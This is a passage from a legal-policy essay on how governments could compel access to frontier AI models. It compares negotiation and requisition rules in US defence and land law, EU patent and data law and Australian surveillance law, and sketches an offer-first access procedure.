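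| Property covered | Military equipment, supplies and munitions, their parts, and the machinery, tools and materials needed to make, service or operate them | Equipment, supplies and parts needed for national defence, and the materials or facilities needed to make, service or operate them; also the temporary use of any of these |
| Payment if the owner rejects the President's figure | 50% of it, and a right to sue for more | 75% of it promptly, and three years to sue for more |
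| Machinery in use | Exempt if a working factory or business needs it to operate | No exemption |
| Return of the property | The owner may buy it back when the need ends, and by the end of 1943 at the latest | The owner may buy back land, and where practicable gets a chance to buy back goods |

Congress required both an urgent need and a failed attempt to get the property on fair terms, so urgency alone does not excuse the government from negotiating. Since a need that allows no delay leaves little time for that, the two tests are compatible only if the attempt can be very short. An official who needs copper this week can telephone the owner in the morning, offer the market price, and requisition the copper in the afternoon if the owner says no. Because the terms must be "fair and reasonable," the government need not meet the demand of an owner who holds out for three times the market price.

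The requirement that no other source can meet the government's need would matter a great deal for AI. Hegseth could hardly have made that determination, since he told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors. An agency that wants to test one particular model for dangers would easily meet the requirement.

The 1950 wording also let the government requisition the use of property without taking ownership, and most agencies that want a model want only to use it. Nobody can now test whether weights count as "equipment" or "supplies", because U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953) ended Title II on 30 June that year. The wartime tests are a precedent for a new law on access to AI models but give officials no power today.

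### Whether an owner can enforce the rule

In March 1943 a federal agency used the 1941 Act against a father-and-son scrap metal business in Omaha. The agency requisitioned about 160 tons of scrap and all of the firm's processing machinery, including a locomotive crane and five or six metal shears. The owners asked a federal court to stop the agency, arguing that, contrary to its paperwork, the government had not exhausted other means. Nobody had tried to negotiate for the machinery, trade journals advertised similar machines, and the Omaha region held several thousand tons of other scrap.

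Donohoe and Delehant (1943) refused to intervene in *Alpirn v. Huffman*. They noted that the power to requisition depended on the President's determination that other means had failed, not on whether they had, and that a court could not review that determination even if he was mistaken. They added that the owners' evidence was inadequate anyway, because it left out how much scrap and machinery the government needed, where, and how soon. The owners could still claim compensation, but the government did not have to pay it in advance.

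On this reading, the exhaustion requirement did not protect an owner who had never received an offer. The ruling is weak authority because it came from a trial court during a world war and concerned only a preliminary injunction. Courts split over a similar question in 2026. Judge Lin examined the basis for Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was available, while the D.C. Circuit accepted his finding under the other statute. A legislature that wants courts to check whether negotiation took place should make a failed offer a condition of the order. If it makes an official's opinion the condition, it risks another ruling like the one in Omaha.

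In April 1952 President Truman bypassed the statutory conditions altogether and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to do so. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either statute that allowed it to take property. The Court quoted the government's description of one seizure procedure in Title II as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" (HistoryCentral, *Sheet & Tube Co. vs. Sawyer*, 1952). That complaint was not about the three tests of 1950, because Congress had by then amended Title II to cover condemnation as well as requisition, according to ChanRobles' *Title II — Authority to Requisition and Condemn*. Even so, officials who think the lawful route is too slow may look for a way around it,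 and a negotiation requirement with no time limit would tempt them to.

The modern land statute gives owners even less to rely on. Section 4651 places only a weak duty on agency heads, directing them to "be guided by" its policies "to the greatest extent practicable". Section 4602, the U.S. Code's *Effect upon property acquisition*, provides that those policies "create no rights or liabilities" and do not affect the validity of a purchase or condemnation. Read literally, this means an owner who never received an appraisal or an offer cannot use section 4651 to undo the taking.

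Congress gave the policies some force through funding. Under section 4655, the U.S. Code's *Requirements For Uniform Land Acquisition Policies*, a federal agency may not help pay for a project that involves buying land until the body acquiring the land gives satisfactory assurances that it will follow the policies as far as state law allows. This gives a state highway department that depends on federal grants a strong incentive to comply, but it would not restrain a federal department that wanted an AI model and could pay from its own budget.

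This is a serious objection to treating American land law as proof that owners have a right to an offer. They have a right to compensation, and Congress has told agencies how to behave when they acquire land. The English arrangement is a better model in this respect, because the confirming authority reviews the evidence of negotiation before the land is transferred and can refuse to approve the order. An exhaustion requirement for AI would need a similar authority outside the agency that wants access, perhaps a judge with a security clearance. The judge could probably read the file in a day if it consisted of an offer, a reply and a short statement of why the reply was unacceptable.

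### Offers made under threat

An owner who knows that the government can take the property anyway is never entirely free to refuse an offer. British officials allow for this in *The Crichel Down Rules* on offering surplus public land back to its former owners. Under the rules, a voluntary sale counts as made under threat of compulsion if the power to compel it existed at the time, unless the owner had already put the land up for sale. A cynical agency could send an offer, wait for the minimum period to pass and then issue the order it had planned all along.

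However, some pressure is useful, because a developer that expects an order to follow has less to gain by holding out. English landowners may likewise take talks more seriously once they see the council preparing an order. The offer becomes a formality only if nothing the developer writes back can change the result. To prevent this in England, the ministry suggests that authorities consider paying owners' reasonable negotiating costs, guaranteeing a minimum level of compensation and giving owners access to an independent mediator. An authority has to explain in its statement of reasons how far it took a list of such steps and why it left any out. For a model, the reviewer could also require the government to answer the developer's counter-proposal in writing, because an official who has to explain why an isolated installation would not be enough is more likely to consider one.

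Officials should also threaten only what the access law allows. A government can properly tell a developer that if they can't agree, it will order 20 days of testing and pay whatever a court thinks fair. Hegseth instead threatened Anthropic with a separate punishment, labeling it a supply-chain risk. A company may sign to escape a penalty like that even when its objection is sound, so its agreement would be little evidence that the terms were reasonable. Section 4651 would not have prevented Hegseth's threat even if it had covered AI models, because its ban on coercion concerns only the price and the February dispute was about permitted uses. A rule for AI would have to forbid unrelated penalties in disputes over any term.

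### Land, goods and things that can be copied

Delay is more dangerous when the government seeks a model's weights than when it seeks land for a road. During negotiations, a thief can copy the weights, or the developer can release them to the public. Land stays where it is, and only one buyer at a time could use the Omaha scrap. Congress has also left out the exhaustion test for at least one dangerous technology. *Acquisition of production facilities*, section 2063 of the U.S. Code, says the federal government may requisition or condemn facilities that produce special nuclear material, which includes the fuel for nuclear weapons. The section requires just compensation but does not require the government to try other means first.

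The comparison with nuclear facilities is limited because copying a set of weights creates another target for thieves, while taking over a plutonium plant does not. The danger of theft may justify a quick order to improve security on the developer's servers, but it is a poor reason to make another copy quickly. The wartime laws also reduced the harm from a hasty requisition by letting many owners buy their property back. A developer cannot regain secrecy that way, so the government has more reason to look for alternatives before taking weights than it had before taking copper.

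Speed matters more when officials need to test a model before its release. They can still negotiate, but more quickly, because testing is one of the easier kinds of access to describe and price. A government could prepare a standard offer in advance, fill in the model's name and give the developer two or three days to respond. If the two sides disagreed only on price, the government could begin testing at once and let a court set the amount later, as in an immediate taking.

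Nobody has tried this with a frontier model, and the examples of fields and scrap metal don't show how long negotiations with the developer should last. Patents and stored data are closer to model weights, because a government can use them while the owner continues to do so. Legislatures have also had to decide how much negotiation to require for them.

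## Negotiation requirements in patent, data and surveillance law

Patent law and the EU's rules on stored data set out how hard officials must try to reach an agreement before they use an invention or a database without permission. Australian surveillance law covers demands for a technology company's help, which are closer to asking a developer to run or change a model.

### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. A compulsory licence from a government allows someone to use the invention without the owner's consent. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, sets the conditions for these licences. The proposed user must first have tried to get the owner's permission "on reasonable commercial terms and conditions" and failed within a reasonable period, which the treaty does not define (IPPT, *Article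 31*).

A country may waive this requirement in a national emergency, in other circumstances of extreme urgency, or for "public non-commercial use". It must still inform the owner and pay adequate remuneration, and the owner can have an independent body review the amount.

The third waiver makes TRIPS a weak precedent for an exhaustion requirement. An army that used a patented device on its own bases and sold nothing would probably qualify, even if it had time to negotiate. In practice, the treaty requires negotiation mainly when a government wants to license one company's invention to another company, which may then compete with the owner.

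A government's own use of a patent does the owner less harm, since the government pays for it and the patent office has already published the invention. The second reason doesn't apply to model weights, which developers keep secret.

The EU now has its own compulsory licence for crises, under a regulation that took effect on 19 January 2026. TRIPS would have let the EU skip negotiation in an emergency. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) shows that the drafters knew this but wanted patent owners to take part throughout, hoping they would agree to a licence. The drafters considered voluntary agreements the quickest and most efficient way to increase production in a crisis.

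According to the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Commission can grant a compulsory licence for an invention only after the EU formally declares a crisis of a listed type, such as a public health emergency. The Commission must also conclude that the necessary products cannot be supplied without the invention, and that other means, including a voluntary licence, could not secure them within a reasonable time.

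The Commission first publishes a notice that identifies the products in short supply and, if it knows them, the patents and their owners. It invites owners and possible manufacturers to comment on whether they could agree on a licence in time and what a compulsory one should cost. An advisory body collects their views and gives an opinion by a deadline the Commission sets. If the Commission still wants to go ahead, it sends each owner the proposed terms and asks for comments again. If it departs from the advisory body's opinion, it has to explain why.

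The owner and a manufacturer can sign a voluntary licence at any time, even after the Commission has imposed one. In urgent cases, the Commission can make its decision apply immediately. The regulation's explanatory recitals tie this urgency to a well-supported finding that a voluntary agreement is impossible, for example because the owner says it can't supply the product and won't negotiate.

The manufacturer pays the owner an amount that the Commission sets. According to the recitals, the Commission should consider the revenue the manufacturer expects, the price that a reasonable owner and licensee would have agreed on, any public money behind the invention, and how much of its development costs the owner has recovered. The licence expires when the crisis ends, and the EU's Court of Justice can review both the licence and the payment.

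However, the regulation doesn't fix the number of days for any of these steps before the grant. The Commission can adapt the timetable to each crisis, but neither side knows at the outset how long the talks may last. Officials worried about delay would want a firmer limit.

### Stored data in the EU

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has the most explicit offer requirement of these laws. The Act lets a public body with an "exceptional need" require a company to hand over data.

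Outside an emergency, the body must need specific non-personal data for a task assigned to it by law, such as producing official statistics. It must also have exhausted all other means of obtaining the data, including offering to buy it at market rates. Statistics offices need not make this offer if national law forbids them to buy data. Small companies are exempt from these non-emergency requests.

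In a public emergency, the body only has to show that it can't get the data by other means "in a timely and effective manner under equivalent conditions". It doesn't have to make an offer first, though it might fail this test if the data were obviously for sale.

The body's written request must specify the data, the purpose, how long the use will last, who else will see the data and why the body chose this company. It contains most of the terms of a definite offer, but no price. The company then has 30 working days to decline or ask for changes, or five if the body needs the data to respond to an emergency.

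The company can decline a request because it does not control the data, because another body has already requested the data for the same purpose and has not confirmed that it erased its copy, or because the request fails the Act's conditions. Those conditions require a request to be proportionate and to take account of the company's costs. But a company can't refuse merely because it wants more money or dislikes the purpose.

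If the two sides can't settle the matter by changing the request, it goes to a designated authority in the company's member state. The Act's recitals advise that this authority should have no right to make such requests itself. The Pentagon had no such separation when Emil Michael both negotiated with Anthropic and assessed the risk it posed.

The Act requires the company to disclose trade secrets only where strictly necessary for the purpose, and the public body must arrange to protect them beforehand. The body must erase the data once it no longer needs them and may not use them to develop a competing product.

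For a non-emergency request, the body pays the company's costs and a reasonable margin. Larger companies aren't paid for data needed to respond to an emergency, but they get a public acknowledgement if they ask for one. A company that turns down a market-rate offer may therefore end up with less, which encourages it to accept. The rule also gives officials a reason to make an offer they expect the company to reject, because an order could be cheaper. The Act doesn't specify how long the offer must stay open, and frontier model weights have no market rate.

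The requirement may soon disappear. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the power to public emergencies, and a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) shows that the proposal would remove the market-rate step along with the non-emergency power. The member states' version would also limit the power almost entirely to emergencies, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament adopts its own position (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing rule stands for now.

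Most of this change would reduce compulsion. But the Commission's wording would let a body demand data to limit the damage from an emergency, or to help a region recover, without first offering to buy it. Currently, the body must exhaust other means before making such a demand.

### Technical help in Australia

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets agencies investigating serious crimes or national security threats get help from technology companies, often because a suspect's messages are encrypted. InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases* describes the Act's three instruments. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to help in ways it already can, and a technical capability notice can require it to build a limited new capability.

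The Act normally requires consultation before a notice is issued, but it doesn't require an agency to try a voluntary request first. Before a capability notice, the government must give the company at least 28 days to comment, though it can shorten this period in urgent cases. The company can also ask for an assessment by a former judge and a technical expert with a security clearance. They consider whether the demand is feasible and proportionate, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and whether the new capability would weaken security for other users. Companies normally recover their reasonable costs without making a profit. Courts can review whether a notice is lawful.

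The government publishes yearly counts. Law enforcement agencies used the powers 11 times in 2019–20, the first full year, according to iTnews' *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year*. InnovationAus reports 30 uses in 2021–22 and 66 in 2022–23. All 66 were voluntary requests, and agencies issued no compulsory notices of either type that year.

Agencies made 69 voluntary requests in 2023–24, Cyber Daily reports. That year the Australian Federal Police issued its first two assistance notices, five years after it got the power. Until then only the New South Wales police had issued any, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*.

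These figures suggest that an agency with a power to compel can rely mostly on requests. They don't show that the companies were willing, because each knew a notice might follow. They also don't show how many companies refused, how long they took to answer, or whether the two federal notices followed failed requests. New South Wales police made 53 of the 69 requests in 2023–24, so the totals mostly reflect one force's practice. National security agencies, whose demands would most resemble one for a frontier model, also have these powers, but the published counts cover only law enforcement.

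The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects how agencies use the powers, found problems with their requests. The official who approves a request is supposed to consider whether it is reasonable, proportionate and feasible. In New South Wales, officials often just signed and dated applications on which the boxes confirming they had done so were already ticked, according to InnovationAus' *‘Sloppy’ cops flout tech surveillance laws*. Cyber Daily reports that several agencies were also asking companies for the same help, possibly because secrecy rules kept them from learning of each other's requests.

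### Whether these laws could reach model weights

A compulsory patent licence could not give a government access to a model's weights. It removes the owner's right to object to someone else's use of an invention, but the licensee still has to make the product. A competitor with a licence on every patent a developer owns could not produce the weights from those patents. The EU regulation on compulsory licensing also imposes no duty to disclose trade secrets and doesn't cover defence products.

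The Data Act might cover model weights. It defines data as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information", or any compilation of these, and weights are a file of numbers computed from such material. A developer would argue that weights are a working product and don't record facts in the ordinary sense. Even if the Act covers weights, a defence ministry couldn't rely on it, because it leaves defence and national security to the member states. Criminal investigators can't use this part of the Act either.

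A health ministry that wanted a model unusually good at biology during an epidemic would have a better claim. If the Act covers weights, the developer would have five working days to object and would be paid only if it was a small company. Its best objection would be that disclosing the weights isn't strictly necessary, because the ministry can send its questions through an API.

The Act could not easily compel that milder form of access. A request must concern data the company already controls, and a model's answers don't exist until someone asks it questions. Because the Act was meant for databases, it would apply more easily to the most intrusive demand on a developer than to a test of its model.

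The Australian Act, by contrast, is about assistance. An agency investigating a serious crime might use a notice to make a developer with Australian users run certain queries or explain how its model works. "Assistance" probably does not include handing over a complete copy of a model for the government's general use. A capability notice might require limited retraining, but the developer could object that a version without refusals would endanger other people if it leaked. Assessors would then have to decide whether the retraining would create the type of weakness the Act forbids.

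Patent, data and surveillance laws were not written with frontier models in mind, so a government that relied on one of them would spend much of its time arguing about definitions.

### A procedure for access to models

Parts of these laws would work well in a statute on model access. The illustrative procedure below combines existing rules from other fields. It is not a published proposal, and its time limits are guesses at how long each step needs.

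The agency would start with a statement of need, much like a Data Act request, explaining what it has to find out or do, which law gives it that task, and why it needs this developer's model. If a competitor's model would meet the need, the agency should buy that one. A single office would keep a confidential register of these statements, so that a second agency with the same question could ask for the first agency's results instead of repeating the test.

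With the statement, the agency would send a definite offer at its full estimate of a fair price. The law could make this price the minimum payment if an order follows, to remove the agency's incentive to make a bad offer. A developer might then refuse every offer, since it could only gain by going to a tribunal. It would have less reason to refuse if it had to pay both sides' legal costs whenever the tribunal awarded no more than the agency had offered.

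The developer would have a fixed period to accept, refuse with reasons or propose other terms. The agency could treat silence as a refusal.

If the developer proposed other terms, two assessors like those in Australia would assess only whether the developer's version would meet the stated need about as well as the agency's. This works for technical disagreements. In the Pentagon dispute, assessors could have tested Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but they couldn't have settled whether the company or the military should decide on such uses. Assessors might also be hard to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough, and many of them work for a developer or hope to.

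Next, a named official who had not taken part in the talks would decide whether to compel access. The official would have to explain in writing why the developer's last proposal was inadequate, and respond to the assessors if they disagreed. These requirements are meant to prevent both box-ticking, as in New South Wales, and unexplained determinations like Hegseth's.

The order could not demand more than the agency's last offer. It would state the purpose and name the people who get access, and it would expire on a set date, as an EU crisis licence does. If the two sides later reached an agreement, it would replace the order.

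A judge with a security clearance would check that the agency had made an offer and that the order stayed within it. The agency would pay the offered price when access began, and a tribunal could increase it afterwards, as in an immediate taking.

### One request on two timetables

In the earlier example, an agency wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into industrial control systems. It offers to pay for ten officials to query a helpful-only version through an API for 20 working days.

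The developer objects to the accounts because anyone who stole an official's login could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan attacks. It proposes that the officials instead work for ten days on isolated machines in its building. The assessors find that the isolated machines would produce the same evidence but that ten days is too short for the tests. The agency agrees to the machines but insists on 20 days. If the developer accepts, testing can begin straight away; if it refuses, the official orders 20 days of testing on the isolated machines.

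The table counts working days from the day the agency sends its offer, and assumes the developer refuses at every stage.

| Step | Ordinary track | Urgent track |
|---|---|---|
| Agency registers its need and sends the offer | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer replies with its own terms | By day 10 | By day 2 |
| Assessors report | By day 15 | By day 3 |
| Agency makes a final offer and the developer answers | By day 18 | Day 3 |
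| Named official gives reasons and signs the order | By day 20 | Day 3 |
| Judge reviews the order | By day 25, before testing | By day 9, during testing |
| Testing, with the offered price paid on the first day | Days 26 to 45 | Days 4 to 23 |
| Tribunal settles any dispute over price | Afterwards | Afterwards |

The ordinary reply period is 10 working days, a third of the Data Act's 30. That seems enough for an offer about one model, when the developer's engineers already know how to set up the test. The urgent period is shorter than the Act's five days, and would be hard to meet unless the developer had someone on call who could read the offer and make decisions.

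The agency might use the urgent track if it learned that criminals had stolen a copy of the model and were trying to use it against water treatment plants. Officials would need to know quickly what the model can do so they could warn the plants' operators. The assessors would have only a day, which may be too little to judge whether ten days of testing would be enough. They could leave that question to the judge, since testing would begin on day 4 either way.

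Any agency would prefer the urgent track, so the official should have to justify using it by saying what harm is likely during the 22 working days it saves. Citing "national security" would not be enough. If the judge found the claim of urgency unfounded, the order would lapse and the agency would have to start again on the ordinary track. The officials would still remember what they had seen, which is tolerable when the order is for a test. But if it is for a copy of the weights, the judge should have to rule before the handover, even on the urgent track.

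The ordinary track can be too slow to produce results before a model's release. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the government would have a model for at most 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Twenty-five working days is five weeks, so if the agency sent its offer at the start of the 30 days and the developer refused, the 30 days would end before testing began. To get results before release, the agency would have to send the offer while the developer is still training the model.

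## The case for ordering access first and settling terms later

Even on the urgent track above, testing cannot begin until the fourth working day. When security is at stake, supporters of immediate compulsion would skip the offer, order access immediately, and let a court settle the price and any remaining terms later.

Supporters of ordering access first argue mainly that elected officials answer for a country's defence and a developer's board doesn't. If officials have to bargain before they can use a model, the company influences when and how the country uses it, even where the law would let the government win in the end. This is a good argument against giving a company a veto, but a weaker one for letting one official decide alone, because voters elect the legislature too. Rozenshtein thinks that the February dispute arose because Congress had never set rules for military AI, and that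 a Cold War production statute is the wrong place to settle what values such systems should have.

A threat may also be too urgent to wait for negotiations. Suppose attackers are breaking into hospital computers through previously unknown flaws, and one developer's model is unusually good at finding such flaws. While the government and the developer discuss who may hold an account, the attackers could shut down another hospital. An immediate order would use some of the developer's computing and staff time, which the government can pay for later.

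The developer might also exploit being the only supplier. If two weeks of access cost the developer $2 million and would spare the hospitals $100 million in damage, it could ask for $50 million, and the agency would still be better off paying than going without access. This part of the argument fails when there are other suppliers, as there were in February. Rozenshtein cites reports that other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work.

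Finally, a court can correct a bad price after access is ordered, but it cannot make up for a delay in access. It can correct a price the government has imposed more easily than one the government has agreed to, as the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1942) illustrates. During the First World War, a government corporation that urgently needed ships signed contracts with Bethlehem, one of the country's main shipbuilders. Bethlehem would receive its costs, a fixed profit and half of any saving below an estimated cost. The estimates were so generous that the company stood to earn about 22% on its costs. The government later argued that it had agreed under duress and that courts should not enforce such a bargain.

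The Court enforced Bethlehem's contract with the government. The majority did not accept that the government had been helpless, because it could have commandeered the shipyards under wartime statutes. If the country needed more protection against war profits, the majority reasoned, Congress could provide it. Because the government negotiated instead of taking the yards, it owed Bethlehem's price rather than whatever a court considered just compensation.

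But the ruling also supports making an offer first. If the power to commandeer meant that the government did not have to accept Bethlehem's terms, officials could have negotiated and kept commandeering as a fallback. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, did not think commandeering had been a practical alternative. His concern is reasonable for AI too, since an agency that seizes a model still depends on the people who understand it.

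### What Title I allows

In the United States, the law closest to this position is Title I of the Defense Production Act. It authorizes the President to require a company to perform a defence contract ahead of its other work. To secure that priority, he can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept the contract. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. Presidents have delegated most of these powers to government departments.

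Officials use the priority power routinely. They used allocation during the Korean War to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. The Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government had barely used allocation since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

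Title I also contains a scarcity test, which applies only when the government uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The President must then find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition of any use of Title I, which is broader than what the statute requires. Officials might need the finding to ration AI chips among all buyers, but they would not need it to place one order with one developer.

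Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company obeys, it is protected from damages claims by customers whose work it had to delay.

### Accepting or rejecting a rated order

Under the Commerce Department's regulations, each rated order must have a priority rating, a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that it is for national defence. Most orders are rated DO, while the Pentagon reserves DX for its most important programmes. Officials do not have to explain why they chose the supplier or say whether they tried to buy from it first.

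Section 700.13 of the regulations gives the company a fixed time to accept the order or reject it with written reasons.

| Type of order | Time to reply |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days |
| DX | 10 working days |
| Emergency order to prepare for an imminent hazard | As stated in the order, but at least 12 hours |
| Emergency order in response to a hazard that has occurred | As stated in the order, but at least 6 hours |

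Outside emergencies, these periods are long. A company can take 15 working days just to answer a DO order, while the ordinary track in the illustrative procedure above allows 20 for the whole negotiation. Hegseth's ultimatum in February gave Anthropic three days, far less than it would have had to answer a DX order. The emergency rules are fast enough for the hospital example if a cyberattack counts as a hazard, which it probably does.

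A company must reject an order if it can't deliver by the stated date, but it has to offer the earliest date it can meet. Commitments to ordinary customers don't justify rejecting an order. The company may also reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if it doesn't supply the item or perform the service. It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

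However, the Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal by directing the company to accept. The company can ask the department for an exception for exceptional hardship, but it must comply while it waits. The regulations therefore protect a developer much better against an agency acting alone than against an administration determined to make it accept.

### Four demands under Title I

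An order for priority use of an existing model would almost certainly be lawful, because the developer already sells the service and the priority power exists to make other customers wait. In the hospital example, an agency could send an emergency order in the morning and be using the model by evening if the developer already offers it to customers. The developer of an unreleased model can object that it does not supply the model to anyone. Title I is therefore poorly suited to testing models before release, which is one of the cases where officials have most reason to hurry.

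The demand to remove usage restrictions is the most disputed, because the two sides would disagree about whether removing them changes the product. If Claude without the restrictions is the same product, Anthropic could reject the order because the buyer refuses its regular terms. That position would be fairly strong, since Anthropic's terms for the military had always included the two prohibitions. If Claude without the restrictions is a different product, Anthropic could reject the order because it doesn't supply that product. Either way, the Commerce Department could direct Anthropic to accept the order.

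Alternatively, the government could use the allocation power and impose its own terms as "conditions". Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has a clearly winning argument. Rozenshtein agrees the question is open but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

That may give the language too much weight. Under Commerce Department regulations, the government's policy is to allocate only when supply is too short to meet defence needs through priority orders, or when those orders would severely disrupt the normal economy. The Pentagon had no shortage of Claude in February; it was already running the model but disliked two clauses in the contract. The President might be able to change the policy or act outside it, but a court would then have to decide whether a power to ration goods includes a power to rewrite a supplier's terms.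 Read literally, "upon such conditions" is broad enough to include it, but requiring a factory to use a shipment of copper for shell casings is quite different from telling the seller of a service which uses it must permit.

A demand for retraining is harder to justify because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that the government can force companies to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. He doesn't think the Act goes that far, and argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it intended to grant such a power. Rozenshtein adds that courts are wary of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court recently applied this principle, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down most of President Trump's emergency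 tariffs.

The government has one argument from the text of the Defense Production Act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Officials could argue that retraining fits that definition. They would also have a firmer legal basis than the FBI did in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts fill gaps in procedure, and a magistrate judge in New York found that it was asking for authority Congress had chosen not to grant. The Defense Production Act expressly permits compulsion. But if a developer's choices in training a model are expression, forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court treated some algorithmic curation as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), though several justices doubted how far that principle extends.

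Retraining also depends on a few researchers. The priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so an order could not keep them at the company until the work was done.

A copy of the weights is probably the hardest thing to obtain under Title I. Most leading developers do not sell copies of their best models, so they could reject an order for one on the grounds that they don't supply the item or make it only for their own use. If the Commerce Department directed them to accept, they would have a good argument from the history of the Act, because using Title I to demand a permanent copy would give officials back much of the requisition power that expired with Title II in 1953, without the conditions Title II imposed.

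The government's best reply would be that some developers already install models on a customer's own systems. If Anthropic has done this for the Pentagon, an order for a second installation on the same terms looks like an ordinary purchase, unlike an order for a copy the Pentagon could alter, duplicate and keep forever.

The rule about items made for a company's own use may discourage voluntary cooperation. A developer could refuse to supply a helpful-only model because such models normally exist for internal testing. But if the developer has recently lent one to government testers, officials might argue that the model is no longer only for the company's own use. It's unclear whether free testing counts as filling an order, but a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to lend as little as possible.

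No court has chosen between these readings. If the government issued an order, Bullock expects the developer to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. This would work reasonably well for a dispute about usage restrictions, since a court could reinstate them. But a developer ordered to hand over its weights would have to reach a judge before the deadline.

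### Two ways to pay afterwards

Title I lets the government obtain a service quickly, but it has no good procedure for settling an unusual price later. A company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one. This rule works for priority use of a model with a published price, but no comparable order exists for a retrained model or a copy of the weights. Two other American laws let the government act first and later pay an amount set by a court.

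The Declaration of Taking Act of 1931 provides the standard procedure for taking land immediately. The agency files a condemnation case in a federal court, along with a signed declaration that identifies the land, its public use and the law that authorizes the taking. It also deposits its own estimate of just compensation. The government becomes the owner as soon as the declaration is filed and the deposit is made. The court decides when the occupants must leave and can let them draw on the deposit straight away. If the court later values the land at more than the deposit, the government pays the difference with interest.

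The owner gets some money at once, and the government must name its legal authority for the taking. A statute on AI could copy both features, but the Act would not work for model weights because it covers only land and rights in land. It also only speeds up takings that another law already allows, so an official with no power to take weights could not gain it by filing a declaration.

The Act would also expose an agency to an unpredictable bill. By filing a declaration, the government irrevocably commits itself to pay whatever the court awards. Before filing, the agency's head must believe that the award will probably stay within any limit Congress has set. An agency head can reasonably make that judgment about a farm, where an appraiser might be wrong by a fifth. For model weights, the agency might deposit $50 million and face a claim for several billion. Both sides could estimate the cost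 of 20 days of guarded testing fairly closely, so immediate access with a deposit would be much safer in that case.

Section 1498 of Title 28 does something similar for patents and copyrights. If the government uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can't get an order to stop it and can only sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its authorization or consent, and there is a parallel rule for copyright. Officials don't have to make an offer first. A military supplier can therefore build a device without waiting to license every patent involved.

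Section 1498 has two serious limits for AI models. It doesn't cover trade secrets, and developers protect their weights mainly through secrecy. They may not own copyright in the weights, because American law requires a human author and an automated process sets their values. More importantly, the section, like a compulsory patent licence, doesn't require anyone to hand anything over.

Section 1498 might matter if the government already had a copy of the model, for example if the Pentagon kept running it after the licence ended or gave a duplicate to another agency. If the developer owned a copyright in the software or the weights, the section would limit its copyright claim to money, so the developer couldn't count on copyright law to get the model switched off. It could still have claims for breach of contract or for the loss of its trade secrets.

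Both laws work best when the owner's complaint is about money. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons in February was not about price, so a later payment would not have answered it. Payment also cannot restore secrecy once a copy of a model has leaked. The case for settling terms afterwards is therefore much stronger for the price than for the permitted uses or the security conditions. An agency that orders access first should at least put strict security conditions in the order.

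### How long Title I lasts

Title I was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it in a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, which the President signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the expiry date to 11 December 2026, so Title I will lapse then unless Congress extends it again.

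President Trump has used the Act since the old expiry date, invoking it on 22 October to support oil production and refining (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). But he used its Title III power to offer financial incentives and did not order any company to supply anything.

A further extension is likely, since Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but renewals do not always come in time. The Congressional Research Service records lapses in October and November 2025 and from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. This year the deadline falls in a crowded session after the midterm elections. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension, perhaps into January or March, among the likely outcomes for the programmes that expire with the stopgap. The annual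 defence bill could also carry a renewal, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the bill's future was uncertain in mid-November. This is a poor arrangement for an emergency power, because officials could face a dangerous model in the week after a lapse and have no authority to place a compulsory order.

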